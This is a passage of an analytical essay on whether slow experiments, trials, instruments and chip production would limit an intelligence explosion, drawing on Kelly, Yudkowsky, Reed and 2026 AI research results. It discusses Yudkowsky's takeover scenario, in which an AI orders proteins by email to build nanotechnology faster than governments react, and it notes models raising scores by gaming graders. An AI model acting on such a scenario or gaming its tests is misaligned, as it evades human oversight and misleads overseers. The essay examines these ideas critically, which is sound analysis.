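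Peter Bishop, a professional futurist, also left experiments out of his comment for *Singularity Hypotheses*. He said he would leave the technical details to others and look for assumptions that have plausible alternatives. One was that the AI would understand its own design. Bishop observed that humans do not understand theirs, and that if the AI were a neural network, it might be impossible for anyone to explain its judgements. He also thought that teams of AIs were more likely to set off an explosion than a single machine. He suspected that arguing about the explosion's speed might be futile, and compared it to asking how many angels can stand on the head of a pin.

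Bishop's point about neural networks has held up. It also implies, though he didn't say so, that an AI that doesn't fully understand its own design has to experiment to find many improvements it could otherwise work out by reasoning. It has to try a change and see what happens, as people who train neural networks do today.

### Kelly's objection and a reply

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had made the argument about slow experiments in late 2008. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he argued that people who expect an instant transformation are confusing intelligence with work. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that a mind can solve problems just by thinking about them well enough. Kelly wrote that no mind could discover how cells age by reading all the literature, because researchers have not yet collected enough of the right data. Physicists a thousand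 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations can run quickly, but researchers still have to check them against real processes, which run at their own pace.

Kelly's examples do not fully support his conclusion that his readers could relax. He accepted that a superhuman AI would speed up science, and hoped it would do so significantly. AI research also does not need mice or particle colliders. His objection is therefore strong against the hope that a superintelligence would cure ageing within days, but much weaker against the prediction that an intelligence explosion would produce a superintelligence.

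*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post in reply, first argues that people may need less new data than they think. Lenses existed for more than two thousand years before anyone saw a cell through a microscope. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels. A more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what would take another a thousand.

The post then lists four ways around the delay: make experiments faster, make them more efficient, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones first. As an example of a faster experiment, it suggests dropping a tiny grain of diamond in a miniature vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall of 55 metres takes about 3.3 seconds, while a fall of one millimetre takes about 0.014 seconds, less than a two-hundredth of the time. But a small experiment can replace a large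 one only if it tests the same thing. That is true of falling objects, because gravity accelerates a grain and a cannonball equally, but not of studying human ageing in a dish of cells, which don't age the way a person does.

*Think Twice* also points to the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all appeared within about six years. The author estimates that innovation went three or four times as fast as before, but admits that the figure is subjective. If it is roughly right, research had considerable room to speed up, as Loosemore and Goertzel supposed, though the estimated speed-up is still far short of a hundredfold.

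One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Think Twice* agreed that superintelligence would be a big deal, but expected the slowest parts of a civilisation to hold it back more as the rest accelerated. The reader gave the example of particle accelerators, which have no equivalent of Moore's law. Another reader replied to Kelly that a very capable AI could combine far more of the existing data than people can, without new experiments.

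### Drugs designed with AI

Drug development is a good test of the disagreement, since it combines a search for molecules, which AI can speed up, with trials in people, which take time. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cites an estimate that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. The trials alone account for several of those years. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

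| Phase | Number of people | Main question | Time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | several months | about 70% |
| 2 | up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

In early 2021, Insilico Medicine announced that about 18 months of AI-assisted work had produced a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that the first patient had received a dose in a phase 3 trial, which it called the world's first for a drug developed with generative AI. More than five years had passed since discovery ended, and the longest trial was only beginning. Even if AI had discovered the drug instantly, the time from the start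 of discovery to that dose would have been only about a fifth shorter.

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest was zasocitinib, on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

AI could help a great deal without shortening any trial, by choosing better drugs to test. Multiplying the shares in the table gives a 6–7% chance that a drug passes all three phases, so a company has to test about 15 drugs to get one through. A perfect method of choosing drugs would therefore produce about 15 times as many successes from the same number of first trials. Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, but that this advantage may not last into later trials. Verge Genomics' AI-identified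 drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial.

Biology accounts for only part of the time that trials take. Companies also have to raise money, recruit patients and wait for regulators. In January 2020 Moderna and American government scientists settled on the design of a Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, and the FDA authorised the vaccine that December. Governments paid for factories before the results came in, and the disease was spreading so widely that the trial could quickly show whether the vaccine worked. This was very fast for a vaccine, but testing and production still took about eleven months, compared with a few days for the design. Trials for a disease that develops over years could not have been shortened nearly as much.

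An AI can improve its own software without developing a new drug, so none of this could stop an intelligence explosion inside AI research. It would affect how quickly a more capable AI could develop other technologies, including any that a leading project might hope to use against its rivals.

### Automated laboratories

Laboratory experiments have more room for the speed-up that Loosemore and Goertzel expected. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. More recent systems also let an AI choose what to test next. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, working with an automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and had lowered the cost of production by 40%. The system worked in rounds, because GPT-5 needed the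 results of one batch to design the next. Automation made each round much larger, but the reactions still took as long as usual.

Work at a chemistry laboratory at North Carolina State University comes closer to a true micro-experiment. The laboratory used to let each reaction settle before measuring it, which could take up to an hour. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group described a version that keeps changing the mixture as it flows through a narrow channel and takes a reading every half-second, which produced at least ten times as much data in the same time. As Loosemore and Goertzel predicted, the group found a way to avoid a wait that had looked like part of the chemistry. However, the gain was tenfold, and it came in a field where a reaction takes seconds or minutes.

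Faster experiments also need reliable interpretation. Researchers at Berkeley reported in 2023 that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials, partly because the automated analysis had misread the measurements. More capable AI should make fewer such mistakes, but until it does, people have to check the results, and this checking becomes the next bottleneck.

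### Learning a job without doing it

AI systems may also need data from the real world to become good at real work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research would not quickly lead to superintelligence in every field, because most skills require practice that a data centre cannot provide. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed thinks an isolated AI would keep improving on its own tests without becoming much better at the work those tests are supposed to represent.

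Reed observes that AI systems get good at what they practise. Much recent progress has come from purpose-built training tasks, and the company Mechanize says it has an engineer spend a week on each one to correct a single failure in a leading model. Programming was a lucky case because the internet already contained an enormous amount of code. For most other jobs, it contains descriptions and advice but few records of people doing the work. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, reaching the present level in programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour (ten billion hours is a year's work for five million people).

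This would be a case of Chalmers's correlation obstacle, with AI research improving much faster than other abilities. It is compatible with the acceleration at Anthropic, because AI research is mostly programming and its experiments run on the company's own computers. Reed accepts that coding is an exception, along with some legal, marketing and communications work, where an AI company can be its own customer.

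Better sample efficiency, which means learning more from the same amount of data, might remove the problem. People learn most jobs from far fewer examples than AI models need, so better methods must exist. Reed answers that past improvements seem to have come more from better data than from better algorithms, and that no method can learn from data that doesn't exist.

The second answer is true but doesn't fully support his conclusion. A trainee lawyer also starts without a record of how to do the job and becomes useful within months. An AI that learned equally well would need some real experience, but perhaps not much, and its copies could share what they learned. Patel has written of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AIs throughout the economy learn on the job and pool their knowledge. Reed cites the phrase to support his view that deployment is necessary, but the idea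 also suggests that deployment could be fast.

He doubts that researchers in a data centre could develop such an efficient learner, since they would lack a varied set of real problems on which to compare methods. They could partly make up for this by holding back some of their data. For example, they could train a model without any chemistry and then measure how quickly it learns the subject. This would be a fair test of general learning ability, though less so for jobs unlike anything in the company's data.

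Simulation works best where people know the rules. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games, because the rules determine who has won. *Think Twice* predicted that, similarly, once experiments had verified part of a scientific model, AIs could run that part millions of times faster than reality. In a later republication of Kelly's essay, a reader makes a related case for "digital twins", detailed computer models of physical systems, saying that experimenting on such a model is a form of thinking, but that the models will not cover everything.

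Reed's objection to simulation is mainly about people. Whether customers will want a new product depends on preferences they reveal only when somebody offers it to them, so the information does not exist until then. He calls the idea Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, but notes that another economist, Ludwig von Mises, expressed it first. The objection is convincing for markets and politics but much weaker for fusion reactors or batteries, whose behaviour depends on physics.

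Synthetic data, which AI models generate for training, can be hard to check. A computer can check a proof, but it can't easily check whether a negotiating strategy would have worked. Automatic grading is unreliable even in programming. Reed notes that on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An inflated score can still be a useful guide. If maintainers would accept half of the passing solutions both before and after a model's score doubles, the amount of useful work has doubled too. But if training teaches the model to satisfy the grader in ways that maintainers don't care about, the score rises faster than the quality of the work.

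An AI company that lacks data could also pay for it. Reed suggests it might build its own factories and have workers wear cameras and motion sensors, though he expects this to be slow and very expensive. Selling AI to businesses is a cheaper way to learn how they work, if customers agree to share what happens.

Once companies use AI widely, a lack of experience is unlikely to be the main problem. A million copies working a 40-hour week would together gain as much experience as 20,000 people do in a year. But some of the most important feedback would still take a long time to arrive. A programmer finds out within minutes whether a program runs, but the owner of a new restaurant may need a year to find out whether it makes money. Opening a thousand restaurants at once would give a more reliable answer, but it would take just as long.

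## Yudkowsky: slow instruments, protein structure and nanotechnology

Yudkowsky gave more thought to slow experiments than most believers in a fast intelligence explosion. He spends several pages of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* debating with himself what a very fast mind would do while it waited for results. He also describes one way around the delay: an AI works out how proteins fold, orders some from a laboratory by email, and uses them to build molecular nanotechnology. Part of this scenario has since happened, so we can compare it with events.

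### Reinvesting thought

The paper is mainly about what Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which lets it do more thinking. Whether this process dies out or accelerates depends on how much thinking capacity the AI gains from each round.

In his most pessimistic case, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the effort, because most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance. Taking logarithms to base 2, an AI that puts in 1,024 units of thought gains 10. If it then puts in all 1,034 units, its total gain rises to 10.014, and a third round adds only about 0.00002 more. Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting better is human evolution. Natural selection did not need exponentially more time for each step from early hominids to modern humans,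 and people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains. (He calls his short version of this argument incredibly oversimplified.)

Fermi's reactor shows how a delay can limit the growth of such a loop. Without the few neutrons that were released late, its k would have been 0.9946 instead of 1.0006, so the reaction could grow only as fast as those neutrons arrived. But if Fermi had raised k by about half a per cent, to just over 1.006, the prompt neutrons would have sustained the reaction by themselves, and the delay would hardly have slowed it.

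Slow steps in research may work in the same way. If AIs can keep improving by rewriting their software and using existing computers, slow laboratories do not hold up the loop, even if they contribute to it. If this improvement eventually stops without new instruments or chips, the loop can go only as fast as these can be built. Yudkowsky's question in 2013 was therefore close to the current question about a software intelligence explosion, which Eth and Davidson express with the returns parameter r.

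### Serial depth

Yudkowsky calls serial time "serial causal depth", meaning how many events can happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented transistors before somebody else had discovered electricity. Intel could, with difficulty, have hired twice as many researchers, but chose not to. He infers from this that the company expected most of its gains to come from discoveries that had to wait for earlier ones. Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

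Computers have great serial depth, meaning that they can carry out many steps one after another. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about 10¹² remarks. A processor from 2013 could carry out about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. Human neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does within a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps. But a processor step such as a multiplication is much simpler than a remark, so these figures are a poor guide to how fast an AI would think.

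In a footnote, Yudkowsky jokes about an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its proteins. That AI would think nearly two million times as fast as a person. Today's language models are far slower. A model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about 30 times as fast as people talk, so in four days it produces about four months' worth of talking. AI companies have expanded their AI labour mostly by running many copies at once, which does little to speed up a chain of reasoning where each step depends on the last.

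At seventeen, Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen when computers that doubled in speed every eighteen months did the research. Sixteen years later, in 2013, he thought faster hardware was unlikely to be a key factor throughout an intelligence explosion. Intel's new factories had barely raised serial speeds since 2004, and he expected better algorithms and the use of more existing machines to matter more.

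Yudkowsky found it hard to analyse the possibility that the first advanced AI might already be using a huge amount of hardware and still be slow. He expected AI to be mostly about algorithms, but he could not rule out that some large organisation would run its project on enormous computers from the beginning, as several companies have since done. He commented that an AI with more hardware and worse algorithms has more to gain from improving the algorithms, but he was unsure whether this would make up for the slow start.

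### Fast thinkers and slow instruments

Sensors and manipulators improve over time, but more slowly than computers. If those trends continued, Yudkowsky writes, researchers running on computers would soon be waiting for clumsy robotic hands to perform their experiments. High-energy physicists already wait for particle accelerators, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. Scientists who were more intelligent, rather than just faster, might ask better questions or get more out of existing data.

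Robots are still slow at manual work. In the November 2026 discussion that Patel hosted, Erdil expected AI-controlled robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed by the following year.

Yudkowsky first replies that nobody has had much reason to build faster instruments while slow human brains would still have held up the work. Once instruments become the limit, he argues, a rational organisation will put most of its money into improving them. Loosemore and Goertzel had made much the same point about laboratories.

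But Yudkowsky then argues that progress could remain slow even after all the money has moved, because better instruments take much longer to build than an algorithm takes to rewrite. Building them might act as "metaphorical delayed neutrons that prevent prompt criticality". The delay would last as long as there were real limits on how useful thinking is without new data or any power to act.

He answers it by suggesting that thought can replace some of the building. If an AI can predict the structure of proteins by thinking alone, molecular nanotechnology "is liable to follow very soon thereafter". Even a superintelligence might need a while to make advanced tools in the thirteenth century, but the modern world already has protein synthesis, cameras that can follow events lasting a trillionth of a second, and vast amounts of recorded data. Yudkowsky pictures a civilisation locked in a box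 with slow internet access. It would draw every possible inference from whatever came in and use its few connections to the outside to get faster ones.

He concludes that a fast AI may well spend time waiting for instruments, but that the total "may not seem very large from outside".

Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that some basic results in computer science suggest that learners who can ask their own questions learn at a fundamentally different rate from those who only see the answers to other people's. The earlier search for the best of 1,024 training settings is a simple example. A researcher who chooses each experiment based on the last one needs ten experiments to find the best setting, while one who can only read old results, arriving in random order, needs nearly 700 results on average. Yudkowsky answers that people are overwhelmingly inefficient at learning from the evidence they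 already have. He may be right, and the civilisation in the box would then have plenty to do at first, but it would still learn much faster if it could run its own experiments.

### Crowds of scientists and copies of an AI

Serial depth would matter less if many AIs could do in parallel what now happens in sequence. People seem to be bad at working in parallel. Yudkowsky judges that the world changed about as much between 1930 and 1970 as between 1970 and 2010, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. He admits that he views most fields from a great distance.

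Some of his possible explanations would also hold back copies of an AI. Problems may be getting harder about as fast as new scientists arrive, or most important discoveries may have to wait for earlier ones. Other explanations concern people and might not apply to copies of an AI. Scientists may defend old theories until they retire, and funders may be unable to tell who is good. Yudkowsky also considers a "hero theory", in which an organisation has room for only a few people who feel that their work is important, though he does not find its mechanism very plausible. He favours the human explanations, but says twice that this kind of sociology is not really his field.

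His example is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a team called The World. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Together they played far better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. AIs in their place could have copied the best player's skill, or passed a half-finished analysis to a hundred others. Yudkowsky acknowledges in an update that the game is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kasparov was reading the team's online discussion.

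Readers disagreed about this in the comments on Yudkowsky's *New report*, the 2013 blog post announcing the paper. One thought that teams of up to five people scale fairly well and heavy losses begin with groups of a hundred or more. Another pointed out that an extra player in a team of 5,000 will mostly consider moves that others have already considered. A third thought that harder problems were the most likely explanation, and mentioned the physics laboratory CERN, where thousands of people spend 20 years on work that no small team could do.

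AI agents have since worked together in groups far larger than five. In September 2026 OpenAI used a swarm of 10,000 agents to solve a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) contrasts this method with the company's cheaper later results. If all the agents worked throughout, they worked 880,000 hours, roughly what 440 people work in a year. No one could have recruited, briefed and organised so many mathematicians in four days, so at least some of the obstacles to scaling seem to be human. To judge how well the agents scaled, one would need to know how long 1,000 of them would have taken.

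### From protein structures to molecular factories

In Yudkowsky's scenario, by the time an AI has run out of improvements to make with software and existing computers, it is intelligent enough to predict protein structures. It emails DNA sequences to online laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build better versions of the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins inside cells. Soon afterwards it has its own nanotechnology and starts building much faster processors.

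A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In November 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 took part in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. In 2022 DeepMind released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Some hard cases remain, such as proteins that change shape as they work, but AlphaFold largely solved the problem Yudkowsky had in mind.

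Yudkowsky was right that a computer could predict protein structures. But this also took decades of experimental work, because AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over some 50 years. This fits his argument, since he had included existing data among the advantages of the modern world. But nobody has a similar archive of molecular factories from which a program could learn to design one.

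Designing new proteins also became much easier. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, a program that generates protein shapes much as image generators produce pictures. For some purposes, laboratories now need to test only dozens of designs instead of many thousands. In 2025 Baker's group and others reported designed proteins that protected mice against lethal snake toxins. South Korea had already approved a Covid-19 vaccine based on a designed protein particle in 2022.

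Protein machinery has made less progress. In 2022 the same group designed an axle and a ring that assembled themselves, with the ring around the axle. The ring could turn, but unlike a motor, it had no fuel supply to drive it in one direction. Six years after AlphaFold's success, nobody has announced a molecular factory of the kind in Yudkowsky's scenario, or a processor built by one.

AlphaFold shows that protein structure prediction was a poor milestone. In Yudkowsky's scenario, only an AI that has already improved itself a great deal can do it, and nanotechnology comes shortly afterwards. AlphaFold did it without any general intelligence, and the harder steps were still to come. Somebody has to design parts that move under power, get large numbers of them to assemble correctly, and make the result build something other than protein. This does not refute Yudkowsky, since his prediction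 was about a superintelligence. AlphaFold can do only one thing, and people did the rest of the work in ordinary laboratories. His prediction therefore depends on how quickly a superintelligence could take the harder steps, and AlphaFold provides little evidence about that.

A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's post describes a problem that people can miss by reasoning but discover by experiment. The reader's laboratory had altered a gene so that ribosomes would read it extremely fast while still producing the same chain of amino acids. The protein folded wrongly and did not work. Normally one section of the chain folds before the next one emerges from the ribosome, but at the higher speed the sections interfered with each other. AlphaFold would not have predicted this, because it works from the amino acid sequence, which had not changed. A superintelligence with a better model of the cell might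 have predicted it.

Other readers argued about whether protein folding belongs to a class of problems that computers probably cannot solve efficiently. The best answer was that this hardly matters, because the proteins found in nature fold easily and an engineer can choose proteins that do too.

The total wait would depend mainly on how many rounds of design and testing must be done in sequence. The table gives the total for different numbers of rounds.

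| Rounds in sequence | 3 days each | 2 weeks each | 2 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 month | about 5 months | 20 months |
| 100 | 10 months | about 4 years | about 17 years |
| 1,000 | about 8 years | 38 years | 167 years |

The 3-day column uses the fastest delivery time Yudkowsky mentions and includes no time for testing what arrives. He thinks it matters whether an AI could act faster than governments, which he supposes take weeks or months to react. Only a project with about ten very short rounds would clearly be faster than they are.

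A superintelligence could improve on these figures by predicting more of the results in advance, testing many designs in each round, and using its first products to speed up the later rounds. Each of these is plausible, and people's slow progress since 2020 is not strong evidence against them. The picture of a civilisation in a box is also a good reason to expect fewer rounds than people would need, though it doesn't show how many would remain. For nanotechnology to follow "very soon", either the number of rounds has to be small or their length has to fall quickly, and Yudkowsky gives no estimate of either.

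### Laboratories that close at night

Yudkowsky argues that if a laboratory shuts down overnight so that its researchers can sleep, their brains must limit its progress more than its instruments do. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their equipment. Since most laboratories close at night, he concludes that instruments do not limit most areas of research.

Cells can keep growing and reactions keep running after everyone has left the laboratory. A biologist may go home at six because there will be nothing to see until morning, and in that case sleeping does not delay the experiment.

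Where the instruments are idle, the test shows roughly how much time could be gained. A laboratory that is open 40 hours a week uses its instruments for at most 40 of the 168 hours available. Researchers who never slept could therefore do about four times as much with them. After that, the instruments would be the limit, unless the researchers also found ways to make each experiment faster or more informative. A fourfold gain is valuable, but far too small to keep up with a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast.

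AI companies keep their chips running at night. Meta reported in 2024 that two of its research clusters, with about 24,000 chips between them, had average utilisation of 83% and 85% over eleven months. Using them all the time would have added only about a fifth to the work they did. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips that year, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, but Meta still did useful training more than 90% of the time.

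By Yudkowsky's test, then, AI research is more like particle physics than like an ordinary laboratory. But a busy chip may still be using only part of its capacity. During the Llama 3 run, Meta's chips performed about 40% of the calculations they theoretically could have, because they spent part of their time moving data and waiting for one another. Perfect software could have got up to two and a half times as much computation out of them, though no real program reaches the theoretical maximum. Smaller experiments tend to waste more. A study Microsoft published in 2019 found that chips assigned to jobs in one of its older clusters were active only about half the time.

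The test also depends on prices. An hour on a microscope usually costs little compared with an hour of a scientist's time, so a laboratory can afford to leave the microscope unused overnight. AI chips are expensive and lose much of their value within a few years, so their owners try to keep them busy with whatever jobs are waiting. A full cluster shows that researchers have enough ideas to fill it, but not how much they would lose if it were slightly smaller, because the last few jobs in the queue may be worth very little.

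AIs that do research will soon make the test harder to apply, because they don't sleep. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball expected the effective workforce of each leading AI company to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, the vast majority of it AIs. Equipment would then no longer sit idle outside human working hours. If researchers still had to queue for chips, the length of the queue would be better evidence than the hours when the lights are on.

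### Mathematics without a laboratory

Yudkowsky used theoretical mathematics as his example of the opposite extreme from particle physics. He wrote that only the speed of human thought limits mathematics, because computers rarely help. He wondered whether it had therefore advanced at about the same pace as other human activities or had gone deeper than any other field, with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a possible example of that depth.

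Since then, AI has shown what happens in such a field when thinking gets much faster. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems mathematicians discuss most had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's internal Claude models.

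The results were also cheap. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released 372 results on 6 October. Leech and colleagues examined these results and report that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

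Many of them were also quick to check. Leech and colleagues found that 42% came with a complete proof that a computer can check, so no mathematician has to go through the argument line by line. OpenAI withdrew three of the 372 papers within days, and fourteen others needed repairs.

Human understanding has become the slow step in putting new mathematics to use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value, but people need time to understand them. He added that people could leave that work to AI models too, if they were happy to.

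### Whether AI research is more like mathematics or physics

Patel thinks the breakthrough in mathematics is a preview of what will happen in AI research, and he argues in his essay that AI research suits current models even better. Mathematicians want to understand things, and many care more about new concepts than about whether a conjecture is true. AI companies mainly want a method that works. Deep learning has needed little new theory over the past fifteen years, so a model that patiently tries thousands of combinations of known ideas would be very useful to them.

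He accepts that AI has so far been better at solving problems than at asking new ones, and quotes Ord on this. But he observes that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask profound questions. His view that the progress leans towards counterexamples has less support. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the best-known problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

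The comparison works only if AI researchers can measure progress as clearly as mathematicians can recognise a proof. Cindy Wu objected that choosing the measure is most of the work, because a system under pressure to improve a score will find ways to raise it without becoming more capable. In his later replies to critics, Patel points to how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which the first stage of training improves directly. He also suggests harder tests, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

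These are good measures, and a company can measure the first one almost immediately. Making the model takes time. To compare two training methods by their success at general relativity, somebody would have to train a model with each method using only old books.

Such a comparison can cost much more than a proof. Patel and Han spent perhaps as much as $100,000 on computing to find out whether better data or better architectures had contributed more to progress in pre-training. That upper figure is about 9 to 90 times the cost of each of OpenAI's mathematical results, including failed attempts. For that money, they answered one question about models far smaller than the leading ones.

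Slow instruments still delay particle physics much more than AI research. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964. In 1994 CERN approved the collider that eventually found it. The collider started in 2008, and CERN announced the discovery in 2012. Faster theorists would have made little difference. AI researchers already have their equipment and can buy more within months. They can also devise more efficient training methods, which let them run more experiments on the same chips, whereas a better theory does not raise a collider's energy. Small AI experiments, which finish within hours, are fairly close to mathematics in this respect, while the largest training runs are closer to physics because a company can afford only a few a year.

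*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, gives a reason to expect less progress than Patel does, even if measurement is easy. It argues that AI models become central to their own development, but friction at every stage wastes part of each gain, so progress looks more like a straight line than an exponential curve. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is evidence against a straight line, but it covers too short a period to settle the matter.

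By djbinder's count, AI solved famous problems at about sixteen times the rate of the best previous year, while METR found that AI models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts solved problems from a list and the other measures improvement in a product that was already improving quickly. Still, we would expect a gap in this direction if improving AI models requires waiting for tests and solving the listed problems does not.

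Another explanation is that people were still doing most of the AI research. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. With people still leading nearly three-quarters of the work, Anthropic had not yet found out how fast its AIs could go without them. If that share falls close to zero and models still improve only two or three times as fast as they used to, the most likely reason will be that tests are slow and expensive.

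## Chips, data centres and robots: how fast production can grow

The texts of 2010 to 2013 said little about how long it takes to make chips or build data centres. Muehlhauser and Salamon quote a colleague, Steve Rayhawk, who liked to describe AI as "instant intelligence; just add hardware!" The first AI would take a great deal of research, but later ones could be made by copying software until the available computers were full. The slogan is right about copying software, but it assumes that more hardware is available.

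Loosemore and Goertzel asked what would happen if the first human-level AI needed a supercomputer. Only a few copies could exist at first. As hardware got cheaper, their number would grow, and they would help design better hardware and produce it faster. The requirement would therefore "only dampen the initial stages of the explosion". This loop is plausible, but Loosemore and Goertzel don't estimate how long each round takes, and the initial stages could be long. They themselves used an expensive supercomputer with unusual hardware as an example of why an AI might take five years to double its intelligence.

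Yudkowsky thought chip factories would hardly matter because they are so slow to build. He compared them to an investment with a low interest rate. An AI that could double its abilities every month by rewriting its software would do so 36 times before a factory that took three years to build had made a single chip. He thought the AI would turn to factories only if it ran out of quicker improvements before finding an alternative to factories, such as molecular nanotechnology. He is probably right that factories would come last. But if the quicker improvements do run out, the speed of the intelligence explosion depends on how fast factories can be built.

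### The build-out of 2023 to 2026

The AI boom has been a good test of how fast production can grow when money is plentiful. The shortest delay in making chips is the time a batch spends in the factory. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, processing a silicon wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Packaging and testing take about six more weeks.

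Part of this delay is physical, because a wafer goes through more than a thousand steps in sequence, but wafers also wait in queues for machines. In the simplest model of a queue, a job takes 1/(1 − u) times as long as the processing alone, where u is the share of time the machine is busy. That is twice as long if the machine is busy half the time, and ten times as long if it is busy 90% of the time. Real factories manage their queues much better than this, but their waits also grow as machines get busier. Owners accept the wait to keep expensive machines busy, so this part of the delay is a financial choice, and customers can pay to skip some of it.

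Building a chip factory takes years. John VerWey of Georgetown University found in 2021 that American chip factories of the 1990s took an average of 665 days from the start of construction to production, while those of the 2010s took 918. He blamed permits and other regulation for much of the difference. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, took about three and a half years to get its first Arizona factory from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in late 2024. It struggled to find enough workers skilled enough to install the machines. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took 32 months with builders working around the clock, though it makes older and simpler chips. Fewer legal obstacles, more skilled workers and better planning might save a year or more, but much of the work would remain.

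The most advanced chips also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and customers typically wait 12 to 18 months for one. ASML sold 53 in 2023 but 44 in 2024, during the boom, partly because some customers had postponed new factories. Lithography was therefore not the tightest limit in those years. It could become the tightest if many factories opened at once, because ASML's suppliers would also have to expand, which they have little reason to do unless they expect the orders to last.

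Data centres can go up much faster. A large one built from the ground up usually takes one to two years, but in 2024 xAI installed 100,000 chips in an empty Memphis factory in 122 days. The grid could not supply enough electricity that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines and ran them for months before the county granted an air permit in July 2025.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants completed in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection nearly five years earlier, compared with less than two years for those completed in 2008. Better planning could shorten this wait, much of which is for studies, approvals and agreement on who pays for upgrades. Companies that generate their own power avoid the wait for a connection but have to wait for turbines instead. By 2025 the turbine maker GE Vernova had sold most of its output up to 2028. Manufacturers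 were wary of expanding because demand had collapsed after a boom in the early 2000s.

Despite these delays, the supply of AI chips grew quickly. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which Forethought uses as a rough measure of supply, had been doubling about every twelve months by early 2025. AI chips had previously been only a small share of advanced chip production, so TSMC could make more of them in its existing factories, though this can continue only while there is other production to displace. In 2024 TSMC also roughly doubled its capacity for the special packaging AI chips need, since packaging lines take less time to build than chip factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimated that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stopped further growth. At the growth rate it gives, 4.5-fold a year, that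 would take about six years.

### Three loops with different delays

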